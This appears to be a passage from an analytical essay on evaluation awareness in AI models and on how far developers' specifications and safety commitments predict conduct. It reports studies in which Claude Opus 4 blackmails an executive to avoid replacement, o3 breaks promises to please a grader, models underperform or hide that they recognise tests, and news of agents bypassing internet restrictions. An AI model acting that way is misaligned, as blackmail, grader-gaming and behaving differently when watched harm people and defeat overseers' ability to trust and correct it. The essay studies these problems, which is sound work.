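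Serious misconduct is especially hard to count this way. Suppose a model deceives users in one conversation in 1,000, and the labeller catches every case but also wrongly flags 1% of innocent conversations. In a million conversations, the labeller would flag 1,000 real deceptions and about 10,000 false ones. People would have to read the flagged conversations to find the real cases. Staged situations can make misconduct common enough to measure, but they bring back the risk that the model recognises the test.

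## Whether AI systems answer differently when they recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is an AI model's recognition, stated or inferred, that someone is testing it rather than using it. It resembles a demand effect, because in both cases a guess about the purpose of the situation changes the response. But Orne's volunteers apparently wanted the research to succeed, whereas a model's response can change without any motive. Suppose developers train a model on hundreds of invented office dramas and reward it for refusing to act dishonestly. Honesty tests tend to resemble those dramas, so the model may refuse in tests but not in ordinary office work, simply because training rewarded refusals in that kind of text.

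Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may behave badly because it detects that nothing in a simulation has consequences, or may deliberately underperform on a test of its abilities.

### Personality questionnaires

Some of the earliest evidence concerned questionnaires. For *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024), Salecha, Ireland and colleagues gave models 100 personality items in batches of 1 to 20, starting a new conversation for each batch. A single item gives little sign of its source, but when given five, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90% of the time.

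As the number of questionnaire items per batch grew from 1 to 20, GPT-4's answers became more flattering on all five personality traits. On a five-point scale, its conscientiousness rose from 3.25 to 4.20 and its neuroticism fell from 2.87 to 2.02. The average shift was 1.20 standard deviations of human scores, enough to move a person from the middle of the population to above 88% of it.

Longer batches could change the answers for reasons other than test recognition, such as the model fitting each answer to the ones before it. But telling GPT-4 that a single item came from a personality survey had about the same effect as giving it five items at once, which is better evidence that recognising the test affects the answers. Rewording every item in the negative roughly halved the shift, so the wording also had some influence.

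Salecha and colleagues call this social desirability bias. In people, that term implies that the respondent has a truer answer and is improving on it. GPT-4 may instead have given noncommittal answers until it had enough context to describe a typical helpful assistant, since its scores on single items were all between 2.87 and 3.64, close to the midpoint of the scale. The experiment doesn't show which set of answers was closer to how GPT-4 behaved.

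These models are now several generations old. The shift was larger in Llama 3 than in Llama 2 (0.98 against 0.18 standard deviations with batches of ten), but it may not have kept growing in later models. Researchers studying newer models have focused more on whether the models recognise tests of their conduct.

### Telling tests from real use

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to identify the tests. The usual measure is the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen test is rated more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. According to Li and colleagues, the best result was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts in which a model carried out tasks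 with tools.

Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 746 newer transcripts and 12 models, and got AUROCs from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model in each company's family did best. If the scores for tests and for real conversations follow bell curves of equal width, a model with an AUROC of 0.89 can recognise about 81% of tests while mistaking 19% of real conversations for tests. With an AUROC of 0.76, the figures are 69% and 31%.

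Some of this success may come from recognising a style of writing. All the models rated real conversations involving Claude as more realistic than those involving GPT or Gemini. The identity of the model in the transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variation in these scores, when ideally it would account for none.

Asking a model whether a transcript is a test may also make it more likely to suspect one. If suspicion rises equally for every transcript, the AUROC stays the same because the transcripts keep their order, but it changes if suspicion rises mainly for ambiguous real conversations. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what models would notice without being asked. This assumes that the models answered honestly, since a model that concealed what it had recognised would get too low a score.

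Researchers can read the reasoning that many models write before they answer and count how often it mentions a test, instead of asking the models whether they recognise one. Li and colleagues cite such figures for two Claude models. The figures for o3, a reasoning model, come from OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), which draws on work with the independent evaluator Apollo Research. The trade publication Forkast reports Apollo's results for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

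| Model | Share of runs in which it mentioned a test |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | up to one third |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, earlier and later in training | 20%, 80% |
| o3, earlier and later in one stage of training | 2%, 20.6% |
| GPT-5.5, a version saved during development | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16% |

The tests differed, so the table can't be used to rank the companies. The rise in o3 is notable because at that stage OpenAI was training the model to be more capable and was not using tests of its conduct. On tests of ability, the same model never said its conduct was being tested, so it wasn't just mentioning such tests more often everywhere.

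The drop from 43% to 16% is harder to interpret, because a model may recognise a test without saying so. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs of recognition in the internal activity of six models whose inner workings are open to researchers. They compared each model's activity when the prompt announced a real user and when it announced an AI evaluator, then used the difference as a scale for scoring other prompts. At each model's most informative layer, the scores separated real conversations from test questions with an AUROC above 0.7.

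At least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign that the model recognised a test, and the internal score correlated only weakly with whether a response contained one (the correlation never exceeded 0.19). The internal difference between the two kinds of prompt doesn't establish that the models believed they were being tested, since the prompts also differ in style and subject. But it does show that counting mentions could miss a lot. The difference was already present in base models, so it doesn't depend on training to be a helpful assistant.

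Developers report the same difficulty with recent models. In the system card published with Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model recognises tests at significant rates and doesn't always say so. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. According to the newsletter Transformer, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, mentioned tests much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it writes out less of its reasoning.

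### Blackmail when the model calls the situation real

Recognising a test matters for measurement only if it changes what the model does. The best-known evidence comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which gave models control of a fictional company's email. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and was about to replace the model. In one version, Claude Opus 4 also read a notice instructing it to consider, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or in real use.

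| What the model concluded | Share of 500 runs | Blackmailed the executive |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 21.4% | 55.1% |
| Evaluation | 64.8% | 6.5% |
| No conclusion | 13.8% | not reported |

The comparison is correlational, so the huge difference may not be an effect of recognition. The researchers didn't control whether the model treated the situation as real in a given run, and whatever determined that may also have affected its conduct.

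Blackmail can be less common in runs where the model calls the situation a test than in runs where it calls it real, even if the belief has no effect. Suppose the model reasons carefully in 100 runs and hastily in another 100, and 10% of the careful runs and 60% of the hasty ones end in blackmail, whatever the model thinks about tests. If it calls the situation a test in 90 of the careful runs and 20 of the hasty ones, then 19% of the runs where it says "test" end in blackmail, compared with 54% of those where it says "real". The model may also call the situation real because it already plans to blackmail someone and that fits the plan. Anthropic warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its action.

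A better comparison is between runs with the notice and runs without it, because the researchers decided which runs had it. About 80 of the 500 runs with the notice are known to have ended in blackmail, and even if every run in which the model reached no conclusion did too, the total would be only 30%. Without the notice, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 86% of runs when replacement was the only threat, and in 96% when it also had a goal that conflicted with the company's. Raising the possibility of a test therefore seems to have greatly reduced blackmail. We still can't attribute the whole reduction to recognition, because the notice also told the model to stop and deliberate. Even when the model called the situation real, it blackmailed the executive less often than in runs without the notice.

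### Changing what the model believes

A cleaner experiment changes the model's belief that it is being tested but keeps the scenario the same. One way to do this is *steering*, which strengthens or weakens the internal activity associated with tests while the model responds. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which steering changed safety-relevant behaviour.

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic weakened the model's internal activity associated with recognising a test. According to the result quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, this modestly increased some kinds of misconduct, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions, and had limited effects on other tests. The model may therefore be somewhat easier to misuse in real life than its test results suggest.

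Anthropic also offers a more reassuring explanation, that noticing contrived situations may be part of how the model detects people with bad intentions, including in real use. Steering would then have removed a useful suspicion along with the recognition of tests. But thezvi reports that steering reduced the model's mentions of tests more than its unvoiced recognition of them. If most of the recognition remained, a modest change in behaviour doesn't show that recognition has little effect.

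In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed a different belief, about what earns a reward. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents such as news articles and memos. One copy learned that the automatic grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task.

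| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

Here the researchers assigned the beliefs, so the difference doesn't come from which runs happened to reason in a certain way. A wish to please OpenAI's leadership can't explain it either, since that would have pushed both copies in the opposite direction. These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the model that OpenAI released. But they show that a model can keep its promises in one test and break them in another because it has different information about the grader.

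How a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test also depends on what it has learned to do in tests, or on what it thinks the grader wants, which it may misjudge. OpenAI found that o3 increasingly reasoned about grading and oversight during training, while its misconduct in many tests stayed high or increased. In one test, the model found out that a high score would stop its developers from deploying it. Between the end of that stage of training and the release of o3, the share of runs with reasoning about grading or oversight rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and the share with misconduct rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

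### When simulated stakes are no stakes

Researchers use staged scenarios because a model's answer to "Would you blackmail someone?" has no consequences. But if the model recognises the scenario as a test, its decision whether to send a threatening email is also an answer to a hypothetical question. A model may say that it would never blackmail anyone and then decline to do so in ten simulated companies. This looks like good agreement between answers and acts, but the same training for test-like situations could have produced both.

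A hypothetical model recognises 80% of tests and mistakes 20% of real conversations for tests. It misbehaves in 10% of the cases it treats as real and 1% of those it treats as tests. It will therefore misbehave in 2.8% of tests and 8.2% of real conversations, so the tests understate its rate of misbehaviour by a factor of about three.

Discarding the runs in which the model mentions a test only partly corrects the measured rate of misconduct. Suppose the model mentions half of the tests it recognises. Of every 100 test runs, 60 remain, including 40 in which it recognised the test without saying so. The rate of misconduct in the remaining runs is 4%, still only half the real rate. Anthropic says on its Alignment Science Blog that it chose its main case studies from transcripts in which the model didn't mention an evaluation, but that this is far from enough to rule out subtler recognition.

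Bad behaviour in a test is therefore often more informative than good behaviour. If a model blackmails someone in a situation it treats as real, that is a reason to worry, however artificial the emails were, but we learn much less from good behaviour in a situation it recognises as a test. Transformer reports that Apollo said low rates of misbehaviour by GPT-6 Astra were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way, because the model showed so much evaluation awareness.

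OpenAI lists evaluation awareness as a limitation of its results for Astra. It also reports that, in a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from its internal use of Codex, its coding tool, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misconduct as GPT-5.6 Sol. Tasks taken from real work should look less like a test than an invented story about an affair. But this was also a simulation, and ordinary coding tasks rarely involve the grave choices that the invented stories were meant to test.

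### Could researchers bound the effect?

Researchers could easily give models the opposite announcements that de Quidt and his co-authors used to bound demand effects in people, but the method works only if respondents tend to comply. Højmark and colleagues avoided putting the grader's preference in the prompt partly because a capable model may see the statement as a test and do what it thinks the evaluator really wants. In one of their examples, a model took a stated grader preference for a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership instead. Few of de Quidt's participants defied a strong signal, but researchers can't assume that defiance is as rare among models.

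Højmark and colleagues trained the belief into the model, which makes it less obvious that anyone is testing for it. But their results don't work as bounds on the model's original response. With the earlier version of o3, both copies broke the promise much less often than the model had before training on the documents, so the original rate was above the range of 24% to 40%. Højmark and colleagues suspect that all the documents made honesty more prominent, whichever preference they attributed to the grader. With the later version, the original rate was close to 87%, but the range of 9% to 87% is too wide to be much use as an estimate.

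In studies of people, the bounds are meant to contain the response participants would give if they had no idea what the study was about. Developers would also need the bounds to contain something different, namely what a model will do in real use, where it may still suspect a test or expect someone to check its work. It would make more sense to vary how real the situation seems to the model and look at what the model does when the situation seems most real.

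Steering could do this in principle, but it has to be strong enough to change the model's belief without damaging the model. Heidari and colleagues found that strong steering made one model return empty responses. Weak steering, like a weak announcement to people, may give a narrow range that excludes the true value. A large difference between the two conditions is therefore good evidence that a test result depends on what the model believes about the test, but a small difference may only mean that the researchers failed to change that belief.

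## What developers' stated values and commitments are worth as evidence

A model may behave better in tests than in real use, so people who want to predict its behaviour also rely on what its developer tells them. Developers state how their systems should act, how they do act and what the company itself would do, usually in separate documents.

A *model specification* describes how a system should act, often with example cases. OpenAI publishes one called the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its equivalent a constitution. *System cards* report how a model acted in its developer's tests. *Safety frameworks* set out what a developer will do if its models become dangerous. Companies also answer questionnaires about their practices and plans. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, sends them one for its AI Safety Index. They answer another as part of the G7's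 Hiroshima Process, and the OECD publishes their answers.

If we apply the terms used for people, a specification contains judgements, a safety framework contains intentions and a system card describes acts. The comparison is inexact because the developer makes the judgement and the model performs the act. But the developer can train the model to follow the specification, whereas a student who approves of flipping the switch in a trolley problem does nothing to make himself more likely to flip it. We might therefore expect specifications to predict behaviour better than answers to moral vignettes do.

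### Do models follow their specifications?

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for situations in which specifications give poor guidance. They had AI models write more than 300,000 requests that set two values against each other. In one request, someone about to address a company's board asks for a paragraph promising that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs, with no caveats. Three AI judges then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the whole Model Spec. An answer failed if most judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous. Each row of the table covers 1,000 requests.

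| Requests | All five models passed | All five failed |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| Those on which 12 models from four companies disagreed strongly | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| Those on which OpenAI's own models disagreed strongly | 17.9% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues designed all the requests to be difficult, so even the 76.1% figure doesn't measure how often the models comply in ordinary use. The fall to 17.9% is also partly a result of selection, because when five models give very different answers, at least one of them is more likely to break a rule.

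The last column is more informative. If each answer in the bottom row had failed independently and at the same rate, that rate would be about 29%, and all five models would have failed together on about 0.2% of requests. They did so on 5.1%. The failures therefore cluster on particular requests, as they would if the Model Spec itself were hard to follow on those requests.

Strict judges could produce the same pattern, but some of the examples suggest that the Model Spec itself contributes to it. All five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues count this as a violation because OpenAI tells its models to present views from any point on a spectrum of opinion, and gives an example in which the model should write a business plan for a tobacco company. But OpenAI also tells its models to be factually accurate, so writing the essay might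 have broken a rule too.

The judges often disagreed. Claude 4 Sonnet failed 48.1% of the answers and o3 failed 35.5%. They reached the same verdict on 67.5%, but two judges who failed answers at random at those rates would agree on about 51%. In one case, a parent wanted a science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied one. o3 passed the answer because it contained no false statements, while Claude 4 Sonnet failed it for leaving out well-established science. A specification can't precisely forecast what a model will do if its readers can't agree on which answer it requires, even if the developer sincerely means it.

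### Scoring companies on their promises

In 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. To see whether the companies had kept these commitments, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* A company got a point for each indicator that its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had met. The average score was 53%. OpenAI got 25 of the 30 points, Anthropic 24 and Apple 4.

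These scores can be wrong in either direction. The companies hadn't promised to publish evidence for most of the commitments, so a company could keep a promise and get no point for it. This is especially likely for the security of *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a detailed description of the defences might help a thief. Eleven companies scored zero on that commitment. (The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The higher figure can't be right, because with eleven zeros and no full marks the average can't exceed 20.8%.)

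Other scores are too generous. Companies got full marks on the four indicators for labelling AI-generated sound and images even if none of their models produced either. Removing those indicators would lower such a company's score from, for example, 11 out of 30 (37%) to 7 out of 26 (27%). Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a step towards meeting a commitment when a company's other conduct worked against it. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

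Since all the evidence came from the companies, the audit mostly compares some of their statements with others, much like a study that checks people's values against their own reports of their behaviour. It also can't show whether the commitments changed what the companies did. For example, all 16 companies got the point for reporting what their models can do, but they had commercial reasons to do that anyway.

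### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made its best-known promise in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind. TIME, as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*, reported that Anthropic's leaders had for years presented the promise as evidence that the company would resist market pressure.

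The promise always had an exception. Williams and Freund's analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, describes how it grew. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the second version, it could also lower its safeguards if a competitor had reached, or was about to reach, one of the capability thresholds without equivalent protection.

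Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the general promise. The policy still commits Anthropic to delaying "highly capable" models (roughly, those that could compress two years of AI progress into one), but only in two situations. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses the lead. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. By July 2026 the policy had reached version 3.4, which still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

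In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons the old policy had been hard to keep: it was often unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company alone might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. Biological weapons are an example of the first problem. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue convincingly that the risk is low, but a long laboratory trial didn't establish that the risk is high either.

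Anthropic also argues that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while careless ones continued. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, telling TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise responsible scaling policies in 2023 and later led Anthropic's revision of its own, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that a voluntary pause was never a core goal. He says the aims were to make companies work harder on safeguards, to try out practices that governments might later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had committed itself to pause.

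In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one critic reports that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another calls the change a broken promise that people had based career decisions on. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in such claims, but that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what.

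### Cheap talk, changed circumstances or a mistaken prediction?

Changed circumstances explain less of this than one might expect. Anthropic cited "heightened competition", according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. But METR, the research organisation with which Karnofsky developed the idea, had already considered in 2023 what a company should do if less cautious competitors rushed ahead. Karnofsky also says the poor prospects for strong regulation were not a recent discovery, and that he wanted the revision mainly to correct flaws in the policy's design.

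A mistaken prediction better explains why Anthropic withdrew its promise. Karnofsky had expected tests of dangerous capabilities to produce clearer results, and companies to object to targets they couldn't meet. The old policy also affected Anthropic's behaviour. In May 2025 the company introduced stronger protection against people using its models to make chemical and biological weapons, and Karnofsky believes it would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something like the policy. Anthropic thus kept its promise while the burden was manageable and withdrew it when the next step threatened to stop the company's work.

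This account comes mostly from Karnofsky, who had reasons to see the change favourably. One critic on LessWrong points out that Karnofsky and Anthropic's chief executive stand to gain financially from the company's success. We can't tell from the company's explanations alone whether it ever meant to pause.

Breaking the promise to pause damaged trust in Anthropic, so the promise wasn't cheap talk in the strict sense. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now regard all such commitments by AI companies as worthless. But Anthropic benefited from people believing the promise whether or not it would have paused, and it could rewrite the policy whenever it liked. Even a sincere promise was therefore weak evidence that the company would pause. Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely.

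Anthropic also withdrew the promise before it had to either pause or break its word, so we don't know which it would have done.

Anthropic had promised to pause or slow down if it declared that a model had crossed the next capability threshold. This promise seems to have made its assessments of its models less reliable. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to declare that the models lacked the relevant capabilities, although he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions. In the Crawford–Sobel model, the promise increased the sender's bias. Karnofsky expects the new risk reports to be more honest because a bad result no longer has such drastic consequences. He may be right, but this approach makes the reports more accurate by removing the obligation to act on them. Having someone else assess the models would reduce the bias and keep the obligation.

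OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work later in 2026. OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the company then stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September OpenAI paused more of its work after an agent evaded restrictions on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic described a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments.

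These pauses show that a company may stop some work without a general promise to do so, but not that Anthropic would have kept its old promise. The companies were responding to incidents that had already happened, and the pauses that have ended lasted weeks. Under the old policy, Anthropic might have had to stop for years because of a danger it couldn't demonstrate, while its competitors carried on.

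### What a false answer costs

A statement is better evidence if the speaker would lose more by making it when it is false than when it is true. A company that exaggerates in a voluntary questionnaire may be embarrassed later if someone finds out, but an honest, unflattering answer embarrasses it immediately.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence adds some outside checks. Six AI companies signed the one-page document on 29 September 2026. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), they agreed to monitor their models for dangerous behaviour, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an independent auditor and have a board committee review the results. The law firm notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though President Trump called it "morally binding". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*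 reports that the government was considering giving the accord legal force.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies later accepted some deadlines. At a meeting on 3 December, they agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by then. The deadlines make the Accord easier to check than the commitments of 2023, though it will be much easier to tell whether a company has hired an auditor than whether the auditor saw what mattered.

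Anthropic's rules show how limited an outside check can be. Under version 3.0 of those rules, it must have a third party review a risk report only if the report covers a highly capable model and omits information readers need to judge the risk. Anthropic decides whether both conditions apply. About once a year, it also commissions a check on whether it has followed its main procedures. That check doesn't cover how well the procedures worked, so a company could pass it by publishing every report on time, whatever the reports revealed.

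In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies, the news agency ANI reported. They could compare what a company says with what it does, which Wang and colleagues could not do from public documents. Their value will depend on what they are allowed to see and publish, and because the arrangement is voluntary, a company can also ask them to leave.

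Legal requirements are harder to escape. Illinois will require audits from 2028. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand information from developers of general-purpose models. If a company supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Even a large fine deters lying only if the company expects someone to find out. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum fine would be €900 million. If it thinks it has a one in ten chance of being caught, the expected cost of lying is at most €90 million. It could still profit from lying if an honest answer would delay a product and cost it €200 million. Auditors and embedded evaluators make fines more effective by raising the chance of discovery.

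Voluntary statements can have legal consequences too. The US Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for possibly unfair or deceptive practices, and the law firm Baker Botts expects it to compel executives to testify and companies to hand over documents. A company that claims safeguards it doesn't have may face a penalty, even if it made the claim voluntarily.

A false prediction is much harder to penalise than a false claim about the safeguards a company has today, because a company can sincerely announce a plan and later abandon it. If a regulator had asked Anthropic in 2024, under threat of a fine, whether it intended to pause when its safeguards fell behind, the company might truthfully have answered yes.
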